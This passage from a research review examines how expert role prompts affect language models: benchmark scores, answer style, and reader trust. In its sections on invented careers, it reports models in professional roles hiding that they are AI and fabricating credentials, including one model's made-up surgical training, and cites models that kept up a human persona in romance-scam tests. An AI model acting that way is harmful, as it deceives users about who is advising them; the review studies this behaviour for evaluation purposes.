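Khan and colleagues combined both ideas in a prompt that tells the model it is an expert in some profession and should use that knowledge to think step by step. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, using eight professions, including mathematician, physician and polymath. They put the role before the question, after it, or partly on each side. The table shows some of their results in percent. OpenBookQA tests elementary science and common sense.

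| Model and benchmark | Question alone | Step by step | Reported expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12b, AQuA-RAT | 20.87 | 23.23 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4.1, AQuA-RAT | 80.31 | 67.72 | 82.68 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 86.81 | 86.96 | 85.75 |
| GPT-4.1, OpenBookQA | 79.40 | 87.20 | 94.40 |
| Gemma3-12b, OpenBookQA | 85.39 | 32.80 | 51.40 |
| Phi4-14b, OpenBookQA | 73.20 | 64.60 | 40.00 |

The 44-point gain is Gemma3-12b's rise from 23.23% to 67.32% on AQuA-RAT. The questions have five options, so a model that guessed would score about 20%. But Gemma3-12b does not need to guess at school algebra. With no role, it solved 86.20% of GSM8K and 86.10% of the algebra problems in another benchmark, MATH. For MATH, Khan and colleagues told the models how to format their answers, and the expert role then raised the algebra score by only half a point, to 86.60%. (On two harder parts of MATH, the model stayed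 below 30% with or without a role.)

The low baseline on AQuA-RAT probably means that the software misread many answers, though this is an inference, because Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they did no detailed error analysis. Their program looked for a phrase such as "The answer is". If it found none, it took a suitable letter from elsewhere in the text, or marked the question wrong if there was none. A reply that discusses each option contains all five letters, and a program that picks the wrong one will give a score near 20% even if the algebra is correct.

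Some scores in the study's appendix are too low for ignorance to explain. A model that guessed on OpenBookQA, which has four options, would get about 25%. Phi4-14b scored 6.80% as a polymath with the role before the question, and 52.60% with the same role on both sides of it. Qwen2.5-14b scored 87.34% on GSM8K as a mathematician and 0.61% as a physicist. The word "physicist" cannot have removed the model's arithmetic, so unreadable answers or an interrupted run are much likelier causes. (The 52.60% also means that the 40.00% in the headline results was not Phi4-14b's best score, although it would still be a loss of about 20 points.)

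Reading failures of this kind vary widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern-matching software failed to read 21.8% of MMLU answers from a Llama-3 model with 3 billion parameters, but only 0.1% of those from Gemma-3 12B. Gemma's low rate suggests that it has no general problem with formatting, but Khan and colleagues' test used different prompts and software, so the rate there may have differed. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that slight variations in phrasing can make such software miss or misinterpret an answer, and a role prompt is very likely to change a model's phrasing.

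The choice of baseline can also turn a loss into a gain. On OpenBookQA, Gemma3-12b scored 34 points lower with an expert prompt than with the question alone, but 19 points higher than with "Let's think step by step". Khan and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step wording in their expert prompts caused the losses on this benchmark. They suggest that the models may have overthought easy questions. Possibly, longer answers instead gave the software more letters to misread.

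Misread answer letters are less likely to affect scores on GSM8K, because its answers are numbers. Four of the five OpenAI models scored slightly lower on it with their reported expert prompt than with the question alone. GPT-4.1, for example, answered 14 fewer of the 1,319 questions correctly.

### Choosing the winner afterward

The expert prompts also had more chances to score well than the baselines, which were each tried only once. For each openly available model, Khan and colleagues tried two professions in three positions and reported one of the six scores, usually the best. For three smaller GPT models, they chose from 24 scores.

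If six expert prompts and two baselines are equally good and only luck separates their scores, an expert prompt will come first 75% of the time, since six of the eight are expert prompts. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because similar prompts tend to produce similar scores. Still, Khan and colleagues report that their method beat the stronger baseline in about two-thirds of cases, which is only weak evidence that the roles helped.

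Reporting only the best score can hide a large average loss, as GPT-4.1-nano's results on AQuA-RAT show. The reported gain is from 75.98% to 77.95%, or five questions, but the 24 expert prompts averaged 66.9%, nine points below the plain question. Only one of them beat the plain question, and it told the model to solve algebra problems as a physician. When the physician role came after the question instead of before it, accuracy was 52.36%, the lowest of all. The mathematician prompts scored between 62.99% and 65.75%.

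*Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) found similarly mixed results on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. Across 42 combinations of model and subject, role-playing raised 24 scores, lowered 16 and left two unchanged. The changes ranged from −9% to +6% and averaged close to zero, but someone who saw only the best results would think role-playing worked.

One of Khan and colleagues' findings is more convincing. When they removed the step-by-step wording and kept the expert role, all six models scored 0.8 to 4.5 points higher on TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, than with the plain question. They had again chosen the best profession and position for each model, which inflates the gains, but the role may still have a small real benefit.

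The researchers also took the best expert prompts for six models on three benchmarks and replaced "expert" with "amateur". Accuracy fell in all 18 cases, by 0.39% to 20.6%. Some decline was likely, because they had picked the original prompts for their high scores. But in 17 of the 18 cases, the "amateur" prompt also did worse than the same prompt with "expert" deleted, and that comparison does not have the same bias. Kong and colleagues saw the same tendency on AQuA-RAT, where a "math rookie" prompt scored 45.3%, eight points below the plain question.

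Models evidently respond to being told they are incompetent, but this doesn't show that telling them they are experts makes them perform better than they would with no role. A model could perform below its ability on request and still be unable to exceed it.

### Models that gained from any persona

Hu and colleagues found another kind of gain in two small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 10. Each of the twelve personas raised the two models' average scores in reasoning, coding and science, even when the persona came from an unrelated field.

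Each cell below gives the result with no persona, then the average for all twelve personas, then the result with the expert assigned to that category.

| Measure | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.35, 6.24, 6.35 | 5.75, 6.28, 6.70 |
| Coding | 5.70, 6.13, 6.30 | 5.10, 6.33, 6.55 |
| Science and technology | 5.80, 6.51, 6.20 | 6.33, 6.41, 6.40 |
| All eight MT-Bench categories | 6.51, 6.75, 6.73 | 6.78, 6.73, 6.73 |
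| MMLU accuracy (%) | 53.1, 49.5, 50.5 | 52.6, 35.1, 34.4 |

The matching expert did slightly better than the average persona in reasoning and coding, and no better in science. If expertise caused the gains, the matching expert should have been clearly ahead. Hu and colleagues infer that any long, structured text before the question triggers reasoning habits the models learned from DeepSeek-R1. The results fit that explanation, but Hu and colleagues did not test equally long text without a persona here either.

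The gains were also in a judge's scores, and they did not carry over to accuracy. R1-Qwen-7B's coding score rose by more than a point with the coding expert, but its overall MT-Bench score did not improve. On MMLU, which is graded against an answer key, its accuracy fell by 18 points with the assigned prompts.

### A checklist for a claimed gain

A reader who meets a new claim that expert roles improve answers can ask:

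1. **What went up?** It may be a judge's preference and not accuracy.
2. **What was the baseline?** If the expert prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning, it needs to beat the same request without the expert.
3. **Is the baseline plausible?** When a capable model scores close to guessing, or below it, someone should read the raw answers before crediting the role.
4. **How many answers could the software not read under each prompt?**
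5. **How many roles and wordings did the researchers try?** The average over all of them is more informative than the best.
6. **Did an irrelevant role help as much?** If a farmer improves algebra nearly as much as a math teacher, most of the gain is not expertise.
7. **Does the expert description contain hints?** It may name the topic or outline the answer.
8. **How many questions does the gain represent?** On a benchmark of 254 questions, two points is five questions.
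9. **Which model was it?** A trick that made a 2023 chatbot show its working may do nothing for a model that already does.

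## What an expert role changes in what the model writes

A role prompt can change much of an answer without making the advice any more or less correct. The answer may become longer and more technical, carry more warnings, or describe an invented medical career. A person asking about ibuprofen reads all of this, but scoring with an answer key measures only whether the model chose the right option.

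### More depth, less clarity

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered every question with no role, with a short role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with a role prompt from a library the researchers had written. They tried two ways of picking a prompt from the library, and the figures below are for the better one, in which a search produced a shortlist and another model chose from it. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told which kind of prompt had produced it.

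| Judge's score | No role | Short role | Library role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Overall average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The expert role added depth but reduced clarity. These effects nearly cancel out, so the overall averages in the bottom row are almost identical and don't show either change.

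Xiao and colleagues wrote the library prompts to encourage professional terminology, so some of the lost clarity comes from the model following instructions. The short role contains no such instruction but still produced about two-thirds of the gain in depth and half of the loss in clarity. Naming a profession is therefore enough to make GPT-4o mini write more like a specialist. Safety fell slightly with the short role and rose only with the library prompts.

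Accuracy barely changed, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had no answer key, so this score is weak evidence about correctness.

Xiao and colleagues report that the library roles made answers substantially longer. When they read the answers, they also found more caveats, specialist terms, structured recommendations and background. They give no word counts and did not count these features. A judge that favors long answers may have scored some of the extra length as depth.

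Whether the change helps depends on what the user wants. On 850 questions that asked for advice, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain, the average score rose slightly with the library role, from 4.376 to 4.403. On 284 questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, it fell from 4.435 to 4.319, a loss about four times as large as the gain. Someone deciding whether to see a doctor can use a list of warning signs, but extra terminology mostly gets in the way of someone trying to understand inflation. The ibuprofen question asks for medical advice, where a role has the best chance of helping, but the gain across all the medical questions was only 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

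The effect varies more among newer models. Ji and colleagues compared answers to real users' requests with and without the role, and had a model judge whether each answer went beyond a generic explanation, for example by weighing trade-offs and unusual cases. With the role, this rating rose by 18 to 20 points on a percentage scale for four versions of Qwen3.5, by 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and by 7.7 for GPT-5.4. It rose by 1.0 for Llama-3.3-70B and fell by 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains remained when the researchers controlled for length, so longer answers alone do not explain them.

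Because experts cite evidence, an expert role could also lead a model to add studies or statistics that do not exist. In one example from Ji and colleagues, a model playing a cardiologist wrote a heart failure guideline that included a fabricated reference. Across all their requests, though, the effect was small. Scores for avoiding unsupported specifics fell for six of the eight models, by 2.5 points at most, and rose slightly for the other two. The judge flagged details that had no support in the conversation but did not look them up, so some of them may have been true.

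### A format that judges like

Judges reward an expert's answer partly for its layout. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the model was asked to write a professional email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, it wrote two plain sentences, which the judge scored 7 out of 10. As a writing expert, it added a subject line, a greeting and a numbered list of points for the supervisor to comment on, and scored 9. The second email is more useful, but the model needed no extra knowledge of finance to write it.

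Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a science and technology expert persona, and its score on the science questions in MT-Bench rose from 7.95 to 8.55 out of 10. They say the persona steered the model toward a structured format that better matched the judge's expectations, rather than adding factual knowledge.

Even the better format may have little to do with the expert role. When the researchers left the system prompt empty, the science score rose to 8.60, slightly higher than with the expert, so the whole gain may come from removing the model's default prompt. In the writing category, the score was 7.20 with the default prompt, 7.30 with the writing expert and 8.10 with the empty prompt. MT-Bench has ten requests in each category, so differences of this size could also be partly due to chance.

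The other results for Qwen2.5-7B were mixed. With the matching expert, its reasoning score rose by 0.40 and its coding score fell by 0.65. Hu and colleagues describe a gain of 0.65 for extraction (pulling facts out of a supplied text), but their full results show a gain of only 0.20. The average score over all eight categories fell from 7.56 to 7.53.

With an expert persona, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 7.23 to 7.46, while Mistral-7B's fell from 8.74 to 7.16. A persona can change an answer's correctness as well as its polish. When asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. As a math expert, it miscounted the outcomes, and its score dropped from 9 to 1.5.

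### A tilt in the advice

A role can also push a model's recommendations in one direction. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical models the role of an emergency physician or an emergency nurse. The models decided whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. Compared with no persona, the roles raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points for 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but lowered it by about 10 points for 201 routine cases.

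A model that simply recommended emergency care more often would produce this pattern. It would be right more often about stroke patients, most of whom presumably need emergency care, and wrong more often about people with minor complaints. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the researchers' description of a persona as a "behavioral prior", a tendency to favor certain decisions that does not guarantee expertise.

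These effects are much larger than those in most general benchmarks, and they partly cancel out when the two groups of patients are combined. A developer who tested "You are an emergency physician" only on emergencies would see a large improvement and release the chatbot without knowing that it also sends people with colds to the hospital.

Adding an adjective to the role did not reliably control how often the models recommended emergency care. The largest model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, recommended it in 72% of cases as a "cautious" emergency physician and in 69% as a "bold" one. Two of the other models recommended it more often in the "bold" role.

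### Whether the role makes a model sound surer

One might expect a model in an expert role to express more confidence, whether or not it is right more often. To test this, researchers can ask the model how sure it is of each answer and compare its replies with its accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence:

ECE = sum over all groups of (the group's share of all answers) × |the group's accuracy − its average confidence|

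Suppose a model with no role answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and says it is 75% sure of every answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 5 points. If an expert role raises its stated confidence to 90% but it still gets 70 right, its ECE rises to 20 points.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o science questions in groups of ten. They report that the models expressed more confidence when answering as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy was about the same.

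However, the test measured accuracy and confidence with different prompts. To measure accuracy, the researchers told the model "You are" an expert and had it answer the questions. To measure confidence, they described a person called A, an expert in the subject, and asked how many of the ten questions A could answer correctly. If A is a physicist and the model answers "nine", that is an estimate of a physicist's score, and it may be right. If the model then gets six questions right while playing a physicist, the researchers count the difference as overconfidence, even though the model never predicted its own score.

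The study used a better prompt for personas defined by race, gender and age. This prompt told the model who it was and asked how many questions "you" could answer. With those personas, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their accuracy. A persona can therefore change how much confidence a model states, but Xu, Wen and colleagues did not test expert personas with this prompt.

A proper test would also need control prompts. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question. These additions raised the confidence that models reported but did not bring it closer to the probabilities the models gave their answers. If "You are a physicist" had the same effect, the reason might have nothing to do with expertise.

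A model's internal probabilities are a poor guide to its stated confidence. Abdullahi and colleagues found that medical roles improved calibration in emergency cases and worsened it in routine ones, but they calculated confidence from the probabilities of the possible labels, which a patient would not see. Across the 30 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the average correlation between such probabilities and stated confidence was only 0.135.

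No sound study appears to have measured whether an expert role makes a model express more confidence in its answers. The extra caveats that Xiao and colleagues noticed suggest that the role could even make it express less, at least in medicine, but testing this would require counting the caveats.

### Invented careers

The evidence is better on what models in expert roles write about themselves. Diep tested each of sixteen downloadable models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, with four professional roles and two neutral prompts. In each conversation, the model answered four questions in a fixed order about how it acquired its knowledge, where its reasoning ability came from, what its limits were, and how it knew that its account of itself was true. Fifty conversations for every combination of model and prompt produced 19,200 replies. Another language model judged whether each reply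 contained an AI disclosure, a statement acknowledging that the speaker is an AI. Its judgments matched Diep's own labels on 168 of 177 replies.

The models disclosed nearly 100% of the time with the neutral prompts and 36.2% of the time with the professional roles, and the rate fell for every model. The table shows the career each prompt supplied and how often the models disclosed.

| Role | Career in the prompt | First question | All four questions |
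|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisor | Has helped hundreds of clients | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Neurosurgeon | Renowned, with 25 years at top medical centers | 3.8% | 24.0% |
| Classical musician | Has toured internationally and recorded albums | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Small business owner | Built a successful restaurant | 0.6% | 34.3% |

On the first question, the musician and the restaurant owner disclosed even less often than the neurosurgeon, so low disclosure is not specific to medicine. The financial advisor was the exception. The reason is unclear because Diep used only one wording for each role, and the wordings differ in more than the profession. For example, the surgeon's prompt gives a fuller biography (renowned, with 25 years of experience) than the advisor's (hundreds of clients). A plain "You are a physician", which gives no career history, might produce more disclosure than any of these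 prompts.

The models disclosed that they were AI more often as the conversation went on. For the neurosurgeon persona, the rate rose from 3.8% on the first question to about 26% on the second. The second question asks about the origin of the model's "ability to understand and reason", which may invite a technical answer. But the questions always came in the same order, so repeated questioning could also explain the increase. For someone who asks a chatbot only once where it learned medicine, the first-question rate is the relevant one.

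Averaged over the four roles, disclosure ranged from 2.8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 74.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Model size was a poor predictor of disclosure, since a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters disclosed in 34.7% of replies and a Llama model with 70 billion in 4.0%. That Gemma model also disclosed 69 percentage points more often as a financial advisor than as a neurosurgeon, so a developer can't test a model in one role and assume it will behave the same way in others.

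Diep prints a full conversation with Llama 4 Scout in the neurosurgeon role. Asked how it acquired its expertise, the model wrote that it had studied biology and chemistry as an undergraduate, gone to medical school, completed a six-year residency and fellowships in spinal surgery and other specialties, and performed thousands of operations. It also claimed to belong to two real professional associations, and later wrote that its brain had adapted through years of practice. The prompt had supplied the 25 years of experience and the top medical centers, and the model made up the rest. In 49 of its 50 conversations as a neurosurgeon, it never disclosed that it was an AI.

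In the same conversation, the model wrote that it was uncertain and that its knowledge was limited. Diep points out that an answer can be suitably cautious and still keep a fictional account of the speaker's qualifications. Caveats in an expert-style answer are therefore not evidence that its claims about the speaker are true.

### Non-disclosure and fabrication

The judge recorded only whether a reply acknowledged being an AI, which 36.2% did. The other 63.8% did not necessarily all contain fake credentials. A reply of "I only know what I know" would count as not disclosing, although it invents nothing. So would one that spoke vaguely of what "we" do as medical professionals.

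Diep's rules also counted a reply as a disclosure if it described a false surgical residency and then mentioned the model's training data. A high disclosure rate can therefore make fabrication look rarer than it is, just as a low rate can make it look more common. Diep did not count invented credentials separately, so the audit does not show how common they are.

It is unclear whether these inventions should be called lies, since the prompt told the model that it was a surgeon with a long career, and the model continued the story. Diep uses the term "credential fabrication" only to describe the behavior and does not claim that the model intends to deceive. A user who cannot see the prompt reads the same invented credentials whether or not there is such an intent.

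### One added sentence

A model might fail to disclose that it is an AI because it cannot do so while playing the role, or because the prompt gives it no reason to. To find out which, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role, varied its wording, and collected another 12,800 replies to the same four questions.

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Replies that disclosed |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
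| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The last sentence nearly tripled disclosure without removing the role, so most of these models could play a neurosurgeon and still acknowledge that they were AI models. A general instruction to be honest had little effect. Perhaps the models took it to mean that the surgeon they were playing should be honest, but Diep did not test this. Calling the role a roleplay made disclosure rarer, possibly because the word suggests staying in character.

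The added sentence failed on some models, which the average doesn't show. Mistral Small went from 0.5% to 90.0%, and twelve of the sixteen models improved by more than 10 points. But two Gemma models, which started at 2% or less, hardly changed, and Llama 4 Scout, which had written the surgical biography, fell from 13.5% to 5.5%. A developer who adds the sentence still has to check that it works on their model.

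Diep tested no closed commercial models. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, offers a partial comparison. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with instructions to keep up a human persona. The researchers asked each model five questions 20 times each, including "Are you a bot?" and an appeal to admit the truth on ethical grounds. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI. The persona was a romantic partner, not a professional, and the instructions required the model to pass as human, which Diep's prompts did not. The experiment shows that commercial models would follow such an instruction in 2025, but not how they would answer as a cardiologist with no instruction to hide anything.

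### Claims of expertise without a role prompt

A model might claim a profession even if developers don't assign one. The near-universal disclosure under Diep's neutral prompts is somewhat reassuring, but a model answering a question about ibuprofen rather than about itself could still mention experience with patients in passing.

The closest evidence comes from *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025). In this study, a language model played the user in 960 conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The conversations covered friendship, life coaching, career development and everyday planning, and each ran for five exchanges. Three other models checked the chatbots' 19,200 messages for human-like behavior, such as expressing feelings or claiming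 a body or a personal history.

In one conversation, the simulated user described feeling anxious at parties and asked how the chatbot dealt with uncomfortable situations. The chatbot recommended deep breaths, which it had "found" helpful, and said it sometimes set itself a small goal, such as having one short conversation. Although nobody had told it to play a person who goes to parties, it supported its advice by claiming experience, much as a model does when it writes "As a physician".

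However, validating the user's feelings and using words like "I" were the only behaviors that appeared in more than half of the messages from all four chatbots, so such claims were not their main human-like habit. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote the opening messages to draw out human-like replies, for example by asking what the chatbot enjoyed as a child, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers did not count claims to a profession or a qualification.

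Their study does show that a test of single answers can miss many human-like behaviors. For most of the behaviors, more than half of first appearances came in the second exchange or later, and a message with one such behavior made others more likely in the next. A model that gives a plain answer about ibuprofen might therefore start referring to its own experience only after the man has asked several more questions about his knee.

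Nobody appears to have measured how often current models claim professional expertise in ordinary answers without a role prompt. The rate matters for training because raters' preferences can amplify only what a model already writes. To measure it, researchers could take several thousand real questions about health, law and money, continue each conversation for a few exchanges, and count every claim to a credential or professional experience. Repeating the count with "You are an experienced physician" in the prompt would show how many such claims the role adds.

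## Whether readers find an expert presentation more credible

Researchers have tested whether an expert presentation makes readers believe an answer more by varying the label on the source, the character a chatbot plays, what the chatbot's text claims, and whether readers think a human professional wrote the answer. The effects differ widely, and the claim that expert personas raise credibility is well supported for some of these treatments but barely tested for others.

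### An "AI nurse" compared with ChatGPT

Landrum and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. Each participant read three conversations in which a fictional person asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze her eggs to preserve her fertility. The same source answered all three, either a licensed nurse writing through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use. The final sample included only participants who could name the source when asked.

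The table gives the average ratings. The first two rows cover the conversations about cholesterol and chest discomfort.

| Rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the person should take it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

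The human nurse scored higher than both AI sources on all four measures. The AI nurse scored slightly lower than ChatGPT on each measure, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The study was large enough to rule out all but a tiny gain in credibility for the AI nurse over ChatGPT. Judging by the published standard errors, the AI nurse's true credibility is between about 0.2 points below ChatGPT's and 0.06 points above it. The human nurse scored 0.40 points higher than the AI nurse.

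Participants also found surprising advice less credible. Half of them read advice that most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room at once. The others read accurate advice that sounded wrong, such as treating acid reflux because the person's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The surprising advice scored 0.20 points lower in the cholesterol conversation and 0.48 points lower in the one about chest discomfort. The drop did not differ significantly between sources, which included a licensed human nurse.

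These readers leaned toward what Tseng and Fogg call an incredulity error by marking down accurate advice. The experiment included no wrong advice, so it did not test for the opposite error, which is believing advice that is wrong.

Participants who were more skeptical of medicine tended to find the AI nurse more competent, although the correlation was weak (0.18). Landrum and colleagues measured this skepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Skepticism had no significant relationship with the perceived competence of ChatGPT or the human nurse. The researchers suggest that skeptics may like an adviser outside the medical establishment. But ChatGPT is also outside it, so the AI nurse's medical training may have mattered to them too.

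### A medical AI that participants never tried

Liu and Zhang tested a similar label and found a benefit. Their participants, most recruited through a Chinese research platform, read about either "DocAI", a system designed and trained for medical consultation, or "ChatAI", a general conversational system. They also read a text that stressed either the benefits or the risks of AI health advice, and a report from an earlier user who had found the system better or worse than expected. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their attitude toward using the system, their intention to use it and the risk they saw in it.

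On average, the professional label modestly improved attitudes and intentions and modestly lowered perceived risk. The improvement in attitudes came mainly from participants who had read about the risks and then a favorable user report; among them, DocAI scored 1.21 points higher than ChatAI. In the other three combinations of texts, the difference in attitudes was small or not significant. The label's effect on intentions was also largest when the text about risks came with a favorable report, at 0.92 points, and was close to zero when that text came with an unfavorable one.

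A professional label may help most when people have a reason to worry about errors and some evidence that the system avoids them. But the statistical evidence for this pattern is weak. The p-values for the interaction of all three factors were 0.035 for attitudes and 0.049 for intentions, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that both results varied with the method of analysis.

### Why both results can be right

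In their experiments, Landrum and colleagues asked whether readers believed particular advice, while Liu and Zhang asked whether people would want to use a product. Someone may prefer a medical chatbot to a general one but find the same paragraph about ibuprofen equally believable from either.

Landrum and colleagues' participants could also judge the advice itself, and they evidently did, since they rated it lower when it sounded wrong. Liu and Zhang's participants saw only descriptions, so the label probably influenced them more.

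The comparison systems also differed. Participants didn't know the name ChatAI and were told only that it was general-purpose. ChatGPT is famous, and Landrum and colleagues suggest that its reputation may have made up for its lack of specialization. Participants' prior experience with AI may also matter. Of Liu and Zhang's 491 participants, 455 had already used AI for health information, whereas 29% of the American sample had never used generative AI.

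Nobody has varied these features one at a time. A useful experiment would compare an unknown AI nurse with an equally unknown general chatbot and collect ratings before and after participants read an answer. Until someone runs it, the most reasonable reading is that an "AI doctor" label could influence which app the man with the sore knee opens but will do little to make him believe the app's advice.

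### Chatbots that play a doctor

A persona can include a name, a face and a way of speaking as well as a label. An early study, *Applying the Persona of User's Family Member and the Doctor* (Hwang, Baek and colleagues, 2020), tested chatbots that imitated people the user knew. Eleven South Korean adults with metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that raises the risk of heart disease and diabetes, discussed diet, exercise, medication, drinking and smoking with three chatbots. One was neutral, one imitated a family member, and one had the name, photograph and style of the participant's own doctor. To create that style, the doctor rewrote the neutral chatbot's sentences in his own words.

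Participants trusted the doctor chatbot most and felt closest to the family chatbot. One said the basic content of all three was the same, but "more faith goes to an expert-like chatbot".

Eleven people are too few for a reliable estimate. The reported statistics also seem to treat each person's three ratings as coming from three different people, which is the wrong analysis for this design. Even if the effect is real, it may depend on the patient's relationship with the doctor. A patient has reasons to trust a doctor who has treated him that don't apply to a chatbot with "Dr." in its name.

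In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot with no title. After some small talk, Drew falsely said either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Later, the participants received a correction from Drew itself, from a web page, or from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, whose title was of this generic kind.

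Dr. Kerry's title did not make the correction clearly more effective. On a seven-point scale, belief in the false statement fell by 3.00 points after Dr. Kerry's correction, 2.79 after Drew's and 2.61 after the web page's. The differences were not statistically significant, but the groups were small. The margin of error on the difference between Dr. Kerry and the web page is roughly 0.8 points, so the study could have missed a useful advantage for the title.

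People who met both chatbots rated Dr. Kerry higher than Drew for expertise (5.59 against 4.72) and trustworthiness (5.29 against 4.79). The title may not explain the difference, because Dr. Kerry had just corrected a mistake that Drew made. In the group where Drew corrected its own mistake, Drew scored about as well as Dr. Kerry despite having no title, with 5.52 for expertise and 5.59 for trustworthiness.

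Sen and Lee did not isolate the effect of the title, because no second chatbot gave the same correction under an ordinary name. Their experiment also did not test whether a title makes readers more likely to believe false statements, since none of the wrong information participants read came from Dr. Kerry, the chatbot that claimed to be a doctor.

### Promises of expertise and an authoritative tone

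The closest thing to a test of "As a physician" is an experiment in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026). In it, 234 Americans told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a situation that had upset them. Some participants saw a panel showing the chatbot's supposed thinking for five seconds before each answer. In the expertise version, the chatbot wrote that it aimed to give "expert guidance" based on evidence and psychological studies. In another version it promised empathy, and a control group saw no panel. The same prompt produced the advice in all three conditions, so only the panel was meant to differ.

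| Rating | Promise of expertise | Promise of empathy | No panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 71.6 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.58 | 5.29 | 5.19 |

The promise of expertise raised the first rating significantly compared with no panel. But only one of the four statements behind that rating is about trust ("I trusted the chatbot"). The other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. The panel repeated the user's problem, such as guilt about not seeing their parents, so it may have made the chatbot seem attentive rather than expert.

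Compared with no panel, the panel raised ratings of understanding and trust by about 0.4 standard deviations and ratings of competence by about 0.3. The effect on competence was not significant, which is odd given that the panel promised expertise. But the two effects are similar in size, and a larger study might well find both significant.

Promising expertise also did not score significantly higher than promising empathy on either measure. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing any thoughtful statement, or from a five-second pause that looks like effort. Comparison with a neutral panel, such as one that only restated the problem, would have separated these explanations from the effect of claimed expertise.

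Some participants did respond to the claim itself. One wrote that the chatbot's "professional nature" made them more willing to follow its suggestion. But a promise of expert guidance is milder than a claim to a medical degree, and it is not obviously false coming from a chatbot. Cox and colleagues also did not vary the quality of the advice.

A chatbot can also sound authoritative without claiming any qualification. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk to one of eight chatbots that asked for charitable donations. The chatbots were authoritative or submissive, optimistic or pessimistic, and emotional or rational, in every combination. The researchers had predicted that an authoritative style would bring in more donations and earn more trust.

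Genç and colleagues found that the chatbot's overall personality did not affect people's decisions to donate. The effects on perception that they emphasize came from pessimism rather than authority. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to give more after talking to them. This suggests that credibility ratings are not a reliable measure of influence, although people who trusted the chatbot more generally gave more. Asking for money is also quite different from answering a medical question, where a reader has more reason to care whether the speaker knows the subject.

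### When readers think a human doctor wrote the answer

The evidence is much stronger when readers believe the expert is a person. In Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, 1,454 Americans each read a medical question from an online forum and one answer to it, written by either a physician or ChatGPT. The researchers told participants that the answer came from a physician or from a chatbot, independently of who had actually written it. The table shows how much participants trusted the answer, on a scale from 1 to 5.

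| Real author | Told a chatbot wrote it | Told a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Physician | 2.76 | 3.12 |

Readers trusted an answer 0.36 points more when they believed a physician wrote it, whether the real author was a physician or ChatGPT. They also rated its quality higher, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT's answers and 0.12 for the physicians'. The answers they trusted most were written by ChatGPT but attributed to a physician.

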